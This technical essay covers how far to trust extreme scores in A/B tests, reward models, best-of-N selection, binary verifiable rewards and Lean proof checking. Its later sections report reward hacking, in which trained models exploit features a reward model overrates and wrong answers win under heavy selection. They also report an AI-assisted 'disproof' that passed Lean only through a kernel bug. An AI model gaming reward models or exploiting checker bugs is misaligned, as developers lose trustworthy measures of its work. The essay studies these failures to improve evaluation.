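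Heavy-tailed true effects also reduce how precise the scores need to be. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a test with 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of a test with 20 million, because a noisy test can still find the changes that matter most. They calculate that testing 20% more ideas, with correspondingly fewer users for each, would raise the total gain by 18.5%. A newsletter article, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes their later finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. Capping scores so that those ideas looked the same as merely good ones would put most of the programme's value at risk.

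### Normal effects with heavy-tailed error

The last column of the table swaps the two distributions. The true effects are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.0224, and the errors follow the Student-t distribution that fitted Bing's true effects. Because S = V + X, the expected true value and the expected error add up to the score. The expected error therefore equals the expected true value in the Bing column, and the expected true value is the score minus that error.

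Here the posterior mean rises and then falls back towards the average, as Gui and colleagues found for Pareto error. A measured gain of 0.054 has a posterior mean of 0.044, while a gain of 0.224 has a posterior mean of 0.005. Discounting is justified, and even a cap discounts the highest scores too little, because it treats an extreme score the same as a moderately high one.

This case and Bing's have exactly the same distribution of scores, because adding a normal variable to a Student-t variable gives the same result whichever one is the error. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores alone whether to trust the highest ones almost completely, as at Bing, or to ignore them, as here. Trusting them at Bing is justified because we know that random assignment makes the error normal.

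### Twyman's law

People who run A/B tests often distrust large results. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) cites Twyman's law: "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". If the law held at Bing, the largest results would need the most correction.

Some of the best-known examples are large in percentage terms but not in standard errors, which is the relevant measure. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised the rate at which visitors became customers by 337%. The test had only 157 visitors, of whom 3 converted with the old page and 12 with the new one, so the gain was only about 2.6 standard errors. Kohavi and colleagues calculate a 63% chance that such a result is a false positive, even if a third of the ideas tested are real improvements.

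A claim about rounded buttons has the same weakness. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported 55% more clicks from rounding a website's square elements. The original test had 919 visits, and the gain was about 2.1 standard errors. Three new tests, each with about 2 million users or more, measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Bing's curve would also have corrected the original result heavily, because the correction depends on how large the gain is relative to the noise.

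Other examples challenge the Bing analysis. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rounded the corners of a box asking for donations. The measured effect was −15%, which the staff found implausible. An outside statistician noticed that the treatment group's share of the data, which should have been 50%, had fluctuated between 50% and 100% because of a bug. More users would not have fixed this error, and the standard error does not reflect it.

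A fault can even make a bad change look good. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a change that slows a website but makes it easier for the software to detect clicks. Users have a worse experience, but recorded engagement goes up.

Twyman's law is therefore a claim about the error, X. Besides the normal noise from random assignment, X sometimes includes a fault, and even a small chance of an enormous fault gives X a heavy tail. Tweedie's formula, with σ set to the standard error, leaves out these faults, so it accepts a large result caused by a bug almost in full.

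The law also depends on an assumption about V. *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* considers a test at Bing that shows a 2.0% improvement in sessions per user. It assumes that effects on this metric are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A true effect of 2.0% would then be 8 standard deviations out, with a probability below one in 10^15, so a bug would be the more likely explanation at almost any bug rate. If the effects instead followed a Student-t distribution with exponent 4 and the same width, the probability would be about one in 1,500. Deciding whether a bug was more likely would then require knowing how often bugs produce results of that size.

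A tail exponent of 4 is a reasonable guess for sessions per user, a measure of long-run engagement. Azevedo and colleagues estimated exponents of 4 and 3.8 for two long-run engagement metrics at Bing, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 for the success rate and three other short-run metrics. The same product changes can therefore produce heavy tails on one metric and much lighter tails on another, so a rule for discounting high scores on one metric needs checking before it is applied to a different one.

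Bugs could also have distorted the Bing estimates, since a few among the outliers would make normally distributed true effects look heavy-tailed. To limit this, Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments with unbalanced groups, missing data or other signs of trouble. The lighter tails of the long-run metrics are mild evidence that this worked, because a failure of randomisation would probably have distorted those metrics too. A fault in recording clicks might not have affected them, so this check can't rule out every bug. The 2019 paper also cites studies that found heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to Bing's systems.

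### When both tails are heavy

If exceptional changes and exceptional faults both occur, the answer depends on which are more common at a given size. Suppose the chance of a true effect larger than s falls in proportion to s^−a, and the chance of an error larger than s falls in proportion to s^−b. A very high score then almost always has a single cause, because two extreme events at once are much rarer than one. Either V is huge and X is ordinary, or X is huge and V is ordinary. If the average true effect is near zero, this gives

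E[V | S = s] ≈ s × f_V(s) / (f_V(s) + f_X(s))

where f_V and f_X are the densities of V and X. The fraction is simply the probability that the high score is genuine. As s grows, the posterior mean behaves as follows:

| Tails | Posterior mean at very high scores |
|---|---|
| True effects heavier (a < b) | Approaches the score itself |
| Equally heavy (a = b) | A fixed fraction of the score |
| Error heavier, exponents less than 1 apart | Keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
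| Error heavier, exponents more than 1 apart | Falls back to the average of all changes |

Only the last two rows justify a discount at the top. When the tails are equally heavy, the curve becomes a straight line again, despite many extreme errors.

Variance is a poor guide to which row applies. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, explain that variance normally determines how much weight each source of information gets, but when two sources conflict, the heaviness of their tails determines it. A very high score is such a conflict, between the measurement and what is known about ordinary changes. How noisy a measurement is on average therefore doesn't determine whether its extreme values can be trusted. Most of the proofs in this area cover simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict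 resolution*, caution that existing results don't extend to models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

Suppose that among results of a certain size, three out of four are genuine and the rest are bugs. The posterior mean is then 75% of the score, but hardly any change is worth 75% of its score. Most are worth nearly all of it and the others nearly nothing. Someone who can investigate a result will therefore learn much more from looking for a bug than from applying a 25% discount. The Wikimedia staff investigated theirs by asking a statistician to look at their data. The same reasoning applies to speed measurements of GPU programs, which also mix genuine and false extremes.

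### Applying this to reward models

The relation between tails and the posterior mean holds for any score S = V + X in which the true value V and the error X are independent. If a few outputs are far better than the rest and the errors are light-tailed, a high reward model score should be discounted by a smaller fraction than a low one. Theorems about choosing the best of many outputs also support strong selection when the error is light-tailed. But a developer can't assume that a reward model's errors resemble those of an A/B test.

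Because random assignment determines the error's distribution at Bing, researchers could recover the distribution of true effects from the measured effects alone. Azevedo and colleagues note that without a known error distribution, this would take more data or assumptions. A reward model has no equivalent of random assignment. Its errors come from gaps and biases in its training data, and its scores come without standard errors. A heavy tail in the scores could therefore come from a few excellent answers or from a few answers that the model scores far too high.

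The most direct remedy is a second, independent measurement. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method by Coey and Cunningham that splits each A/B test into two smaller ones and uses the first result to predict the second. Because luck in the first half is independent of luck in the second, the average second result at each level of the first estimates the posterior mean without any assumptions about tails.

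For a reward model, the second measurement can't come from another reward model trained on the same preferences. If both overrate answers formatted as lists, their agreement will look like evidence of quality. Bugs in A/B tests can cause the same problem, since a fault in recording clicks affects both halves. A developer would do better to have careful human judges rate a sample of outputs at each score level, with extra samples from the highest level, and see whether the average rating flattens as scores rise.

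Selecting the largest result does not by itself justify a further discount. Winners tend to have been lucky (the winner's curse), but a correct posterior mean already allows for that luck. Mudd and colleagues say this holds when each experiment tests a different change. It fails when a firm tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests. For reward models, picking the best of 100 different answers resembles testing different changes, while scoring one answer 100 times with a noisy grader and reporting the highest score resembles repeating one test.

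During training, a language model can learn which features of an answer produce large errors in the score and use them more often, as the models trained on raw scores did with lists and advice to see a doctor. This makes large errors more common and can move the score from the Bing column of the table towards the last one. Bing's engineers didn't have this problem because they couldn't design a change that would get a lucky split of users. Testing more ideas therefore didn't make each test noisier. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so a posterior mean estimated from that model's own answers stays valid, as long as the estimate uses enough answers with scores as high as those best-of-N will select.

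## Picking the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Best-of-N relies on a reward model's highest scores more than any other common use does, because it keeps only the top-scoring answer out of, for example, 1,000. Applying a sigmoid to the scores preserves their order and so doesn't change which answer is chosen. A developer who distrusts the top scores therefore needs another remedy. No remedy is necessary if the reward model's error has a thin tail and the same spread for good and bad answers, but in real reward models the spread often differs.

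### When the error is independent of value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model selection as keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold t. They then work out what happens to the average true value of those outputs as t rises. Increasing N in best-of-N has a similar effect, since the best of 1,000 answers typically comes from about the top 0.1%. If V and X are independent, they prove that:

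- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected outputs grows without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's (for power laws, by more than 1 in the exponent), the average V of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs.

In the thin-tailed case, the expected V of the selected answer grows slowly with N. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected V is 1.09 at N = 10, 1.77 at N = 100 and 2.29 at N = 1,000.

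The effect of the tail is easiest to see when V takes only two values. Suppose half the answers are correct, with V = 1, and half are wrong, with V = 0. The table shows how many times more likely a score is to come from a correct answer than from a wrong one.

| Error | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 | 245 | 13,000 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
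| Power law, exponent 3 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With normal error, the correct answers' one-point advantage matters more as the score rises. If the error follows a power law, one point is trivial compared with the errors that produce high scores. Exponential error, the borderline case, counts as light-tailed, but a score of 10 is no better evidence of a correct answer than a score of 3. The theorem therefore requires a tail thinner than any exponential.

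The same distinction matters in training with a KL penalty. At the optimum, training has multiplied each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(S/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If the error X is independent of the true value V, and its tail is thin enough for e^(X/β) to have a finite average, the error cancels out. The trained model then has the same average V as if it had been trained on the true values.

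When scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score with very little KL divergence by producing extreme outputs slightly more often. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is initially t^−3. If the model changes so that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000, its average rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead one in 100,000 outputs scores above a million, the average also rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

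A bounded reward prevents this, so heavy-tailed error is a good reason to discount high scores in training. But Kwa and colleagues warn against bounding a reward whose true values are heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its developer clips the profits it trains on.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring text then found a sequence that scored 2.2, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making the chat model produce it 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered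 only a tiny part of the possible texts.

If those errors were also independent of value, harder optimisation should not reduce true value. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that it did when they optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent.

### When the error depends on value

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, V, but selection still stops working. V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error.

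An excellent output must have a true value of 6 to score 6, and about one output in a billion is that good. A mediocre output needs an error of 5 or more, which is 2.5 standard deviations and far more common. Almost every output that scores 6 is therefore mediocre. The expected true value V is 0.87 for a score of 2 but only 0.29 for a score of 4.

If all outputs had the wide error, the expected V would be 0.4 for a score of 2 and 0.8 for a score of 4, and would keep rising with the score. Scoring nearly a third of the outputs without error makes the reward model more accurate overall but its highest scores less informative.

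The paper gives the limit of the average V at very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1. Among the mediocre outputs, those with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, so they make up most of the outputs above the threshold. The gain from selection is therefore limited in this example. It vanishes if we change the example slightly so that the wide errors affect only outputs with V between −1 and 0, because the limit is then 0, the average V of all outputs.

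Dependence does not always do this much damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where V and X are jointly normal and correlated. At high thresholds, each extra point of score adds

(Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov)

points to the expected V, where Cov is the covariance of V and X. This is positive whenever V varies more than X, whatever the correlation. It can be negative when X varies more. If the error has twice the standard deviation of V and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point.

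Dependence between error and value can also make heavy-tailed error more harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least valuable outputs tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the value V to its minimum, which is worse than picking at random.

### Correct answers against wrong ones

When a problem has a checkable answer, researchers can measure how the error depends on value by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a competition between correct and wrong answers. The program succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

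With two samples, the reward model affects accuracy only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so best-of-2 beats a single sample exactly when the reward model scores the correct answer higher in more than half of such pairs. With thousands of samples, the best scores among correct answers and among wrong answers both come from far out in each group's upper tail, and the selected answer comes from the group with the fatter upper tail. Neither tail has to be heavy in the technical sense. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually supplies the top score as the number of samples grows, even if its mean is lower.

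Accuracy can therefore rise at first and fall later. Let the correct answers' scores have mean μ_c and spread σ_c, and let the wrong answers' scores have mean μ_w and spread σ_w. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln n) spreads above the mean. The two groups' best scores are then equal when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives the turnover point:

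n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a mean gap of 2 and a spread gap of 1, n* is e², or about 7. Narrowing the spread gap to 0.5 raises n* to e⁸, or about 3,000. Whether a developer should sample seven answers or thousands can therefore depend on a modest difference in spread.

The formula is only a rough approximation. It puts the largest of seven draws 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, when the true average is 1.35, and it doesn't account for how many of the answers are correct. In simulations with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues found that n* was close to the N that gave the highest accuracy.

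If the error were independent of value, scores for correct and wrong answers would have the same spread. If those scores were also normally distributed, with a higher mean for correct answers, accuracy would keep rising with N. For accuracy to rise and then fall, errors must be more widely spread for wrong answers than for correct ones, much as they were for mediocre outputs in the example from Kwa and colleagues.

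Even when correct answers' scores have the fatter tail, selection by a reward model improves with the number of samples, N, much more slowly than selection by a perfect checker. Suppose 1% of answers are correct. A perfect checker finds no correct answer 37% of the time with 100 samples, but almost always finds one with 10,000. If a reward model gives correct and incorrect answers the same mean score, but correct answers' scores have 1.2 times the spread, then at large N a hundred times as many samples cuts its failure rate only six- or sevenfold.

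### Six reward models and 10,000 answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing dataset of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems include school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking, scored the answers. To estimate accuracy at each N, the researchers drew N answers at random, kept the one with the highest score and repeated this 1,000 times.

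The table gives the mean scores and spreads for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B or the weaker Pythia-12B generated the answers. The last column applies the turnover formula to a hypothetical problem with exactly that row's figures.

| Problems and answering model | Reward model | Mean, correct / wrong | Spread, correct / wrong | Rough n* |
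|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 20 |
| GSM8K, Llama | Allen Institute | 0.4 / −0.9 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 20 |
| GSM8K, Llama | Skywork Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 4.7 / 5.3 | Over 1,000 |
| GSM8K, Llama | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 2.3 | 300 |
| GSM8K, Llama | Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 50 |
| GSM8K, Llama | Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 100 |
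| MATH, Llama | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 1.4 / 2.1 | 4 |
| MATH, Llama | Allen Institute | −0.1 / −1.0 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 10 |
| MATH, Llama | Skywork Llama 8B | 18 / 11 | 7.3 / 8.6 | Over 1,000 |
| MATH, Llama | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 6.1 / 3.4 | 1.9 / 2.8 | 70 |
| MATH, Llama | Skywork Qwen 4B | 17 / 11 | 5.9 / 4.7 | None |
| MATH, Llama | Skywork Qwen 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 3.5 | Over 1,000 |
| MATH, Pythia | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 40 |
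| MATH, Pythia | Allen Institute | −3.8 / −5.3 | 1.5 / 1.6 | Over 1,000 |
| MATH, Pythia | Skywork Llama 8B | 0.3 / −6.1 | 6.5 / 6.9 | Over 1,000 |
| MATH, Pythia | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | −0.9 / −4.2 | 3.1 / 3.3 | Over 1,000 |
| MATH, Pythia | Skywork Qwen 4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 4.1 / 3.9 | None |
| MATH, Pythia | Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.8 / −5.2 | 4.4 / 4.5 | Over 1,000 |

All six reward models give correct answers a higher mean score than wrong answers in every row. But the scores of wrong answers have the larger spread in 16 of the 18 rows. The exceptions are the two MATH rows for Skywork Qwen 4B.

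Yano and colleagues also made the comparison for individual problems. Their figures imply the following split:

| Higher mean | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy as N grows | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | 18% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls | 10% |

On these figures, accuracy should eventually fall on about 80% of problems as N grows. Yet average accuracy over the whole dataset rose with every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192 samples, for all four reward models in the paper's detailed results. The table compares this average with accuracy on the problems the paper classes as reward hacking.

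| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

One reason for the mismatch is that the turnover may come well after 8,192 samples. Another is that the spread includes both ends of the distribution, while best-of-N uses only the top. In most of the Llama rows, the wrong answers' scores have a longer tail on the low side, so part of their larger spread comes from very low scores that best-of-N would never pick. The normal distribution is also often a poor fit. For Skywork Qwen 8B on Pythia's answers, the normal distribution passed a standard test of fit for the wrong answers on only 9% of problems,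 while a skewed version passed on 41%.

The fall in the hacking cases is not very surprising, since that group was chosen for reward hacking. The results at N = 8,192 also depend on very few answers per problem, because the draws come from a pool of only 10,000. Still, overall accuracy rose while accuracy on some problems fell. A developer who stopped at 32 samples on every problem would protect the hacking cases but give up about three to six points of overall accuracy.

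Yano and colleagues propose stopping early only on the problems that seem to need it. Their method fits two overlapping normal curves to a problem's scores and assumes the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, sampling stops at the estimated turnover, but never before 32 samples. With Skywork Qwen 8B and a budget of 8,192 samples, this cut sampling by 28% and barely changed overall accuracy. Accuracy in the hacking cases rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, so most of the damage remained. With the Allen Institute's model, overall accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.0%.

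### Rules that adjust their caution

Other methods keep all the samples and change how the program chooses among them. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, pick an answer at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, they give each answer the weight

[1 + (α − 1) S/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores overall and α, which lies between 1 and 2, sets the degree of caution. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(S/λ), the same as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is 1 + S/λ, which matches a cautious rule that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. With λ at 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 is 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule. The ratio is 2.9 at α = 1.5 and only 1.8 at α = 2.

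This is a discount in another form. The same weights result from putting the scores through

f(S) = λ/(α − 1) × ln[1 + (α − 1) S/λ]

and then using soft best-of-N. The logarithm makes gains at high scores count for less, and a larger α bends the curve more. Best-of-Tails therefore chooses a different discount for each prompt.

It makes that choice based on how closely the scores crowd together near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call a crowded top a "heavy tail", meaning that high scores are common. Scores with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. They assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If the maximum is 1, the chance of scoring above 0.9 is then 79% when κ is 10, 10% when κ is 1, and one in ten billion when κ is 0.1.

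The program estimates κ from the top √N scores for each prompt and sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, so a typical prompt gets an α of 1.5. If many answers score near the maximum, the rule is cautious, because pushing for the very top brings little gain and may favour answers with large errors. If high scores are rare, the rule pursues them more aggressively. This advice is compatible with the theorems on heavy-tailed error, but it doesn't follow from them, since it concerns a different property of a different quantity.

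Hsu and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N, soft best-of-N and the fixed cautious rule, using up to 1,024 samples. Three small language models answered mathematics and chemistry questions, and a fourth answered open-ended prompts. Four reward models scored the answers.

As the number of sampled answers, N, grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N usually improved and then got worse. The cautious rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the cautious rule and also avoided the decline. It beat all the fixed rules with Mistral-7B and a Gemma reward model on MATH. With Llama-3-3B and a Llama reward model on multiple-choice questions, it only matched best-of-N, so being cautious had no benefit. With Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, it behaved like the cautious rule.

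The results favour varying the discount by prompt over using one discount everywhere. The method's basic weakness is that it decides how far to trust the top scores from the scores alone. The Bing experiments showed that the same scores can result from excellent outputs or from large errors. Hsu and colleagues also report that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and can go wrong when the scores form several clusters. Problems whose answers are either correct or wrong can easily produce two clusters.

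A separate signal of error avoids part of this weakness. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. This penalty can change which answer ranks first.

The researchers tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well it transfers. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512.

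| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer. This method beat the reward model in all three tests. It also beat the combined method in two of them, so in those two the developer would have done better to ignore the scores than to discount them.

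The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on its score, so an excellent answer loses as many points as an equally unusual bad one. This may do little harm on school mathematics, where typical answers are often correct, but it could do much more harm on a task where the best answers are rare and unlike the rest.

### Validating a reward model for best-of-N

A reward model's average accuracy says little about its value for best-of-N. Consider two reward models with normally distributed scores:

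| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Mean 2, spread 1 | Mean 1, spread 1.5 |
| Wrong answers | Mean 0, spread 2 | Mean 0, spread 1.5 |
| Prefers the correct answer in a random pair | 81% | 68% |
| Picks a correct answer from 500 correct and 500 wrong | About 9% | About 90% |

Model A would do better in a test on pairs of answers, but it would do very badly at N = 1,000. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models from near the top of a public ranking, and for most of them, scores varied more among wrong answers than among correct ones.

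To validate a reward model for picking the best of many answers, a developer needs to check the answers it ranks first when it chooses from as many as it will in use. The language model writes that many answers to each of several hundred prompts. The developer then uses an answer key or careful human judges to grade the highest-scoring answer from samples of several sizes, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

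Most of the work is computation. With 300 prompts and N = 1,000, the reward model scores 300,000 answers, but the judges grade at most 300 at each N. If 80% of the selected answers are good, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. Generating more answers to the same prompts would not reduce it much, because each prompt still yields only one selected answer.

If quality is still rising at the number of answers (N) the developer plans to sample, discounting high scores is not justified and could discard real gains. If quality peaks at N = 50, the simplest remedy is to sample 50 answers. The developer should also check different kinds of prompts separately, because in experiments by Yano and colleagues, accuracy on some problems collapsed even as overall accuracy rose.

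A good result at N = 100 does not validate the reward model at N = 10,000, where the winners come from a part of the tail that the test barely reached. The developer also needs to test again after changing the language model, including by training it for best-of-N, because the changed model may make new kinds of errors. For open-ended prompts without an answer key, the test can't detect errors that the judges share with the reward model.

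## Proof checkers and test suites that only say pass or fail

A developer who trains a model to write proofs or programs often doesn't need a reward model. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, and a test suite runs each program on a set of chosen inputs and passes it if every output is right. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards, and most take only two values, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Discounting high scores is meant to shrink the gaps between them relative to the gaps lower down, so it does nothing useful on a scale with only one gap. A checker can still accept a wrong output (a false pass), but no transformation of the reward can remove such errors.

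### Why two levels leave nothing to discount

Let r be the reward, either 0 or 1, and let f be any strictly increasing transformation. Write a for f(0) and k for f(1) − f(0), which is positive. Then for both possible values of r,

f(r) = a + kr

When the reward r is 0 for a fail and 1 for a pass, f(r) equals a + kr, a straight line, even if f is curved elsewhere. For the sigmoid with its reference at 0, a is 0.5 and k is 0.231.

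Under a KL penalty, training on f(r) means maximising

average of f(r) − β × KL = a + k × [average of r − (β/k) × KL]

Adding a to the whole objective and multiplying it by k don't change which model is best, so the result is the same as training on the raw pass/fail scores with β/k in place of β. The sigmoid makes a β of 0.1 act like 0.43, while the convex transformation e^s makes it act like 0.058.

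Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses what β controls in this setting. At the optimum, every passing output gains the same factor of e^(1/β) over every failing one, and the passing outputs keep the relative probabilities that they had in the starting model. If the starting model passes at a rate A, the pass rate μ at the optimum therefore satisfies

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) × A/(1 − A)

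A developer needs a β of about 0.147 to raise the pass rate from 1% to 90%. With the sigmoid and the same β, it would reach only 4.6%. Dividing β by 4.3 restores the 90% pass rate and makes the model trained with the sigmoid identical to the one trained without it.

Group standardisation removes even this effect. Let p be the share of attempts in a group that pass. The transformed rewards have mean a + kp and standard deviation k√(p(1 − p)), so

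advantage = (a + kr − a − kp) / (k√(p(1 − p))) = (r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Both a and k cancel, so the transformation changes no advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines GRPO with the KL penalty as a separate term outside the advantage, which leaves the effective β unchanged too. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so k stays in the advantage and changes the effective β.

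A curve can still matter if a developer applies it to the pass rate on a whole problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which approximately maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem then counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easier one. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, MaxRL used attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO when a perfect checker picked out the correct ones. The logarithm discounts easy problems to direct effort towards hard ones, not because a pass is in doubt.

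### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "integer" or "list" in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. To check the proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement.

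A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote it or how unreliable that author usually is. Authors usually build on existing theorems, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 that new proofs can cite.

The kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is dangerous because it can have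 a correct proof.

A Lean check can pass without covering a paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large body of AI-generated mathematics that included 290 theorems with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 of these whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that every theorem with Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

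Comparing the two statements is usually easy for an expert, but it can be a large job when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the ones for the rarest groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

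The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's check only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The Lean developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a formal report, according to an account that forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The notes to a September release of Lean (2026) list three more such bugs, which developers found by using AI to attack the kernel.

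The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through checkers written by other people, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. However, the checker nanoda did not have the July bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both, according to the notes to the July release of Lean (2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger remedy, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. This guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked.

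Finally, a proof may depend on extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and an author can add others, including the theorem itself, so a careful check lists every axiom the result depends on.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

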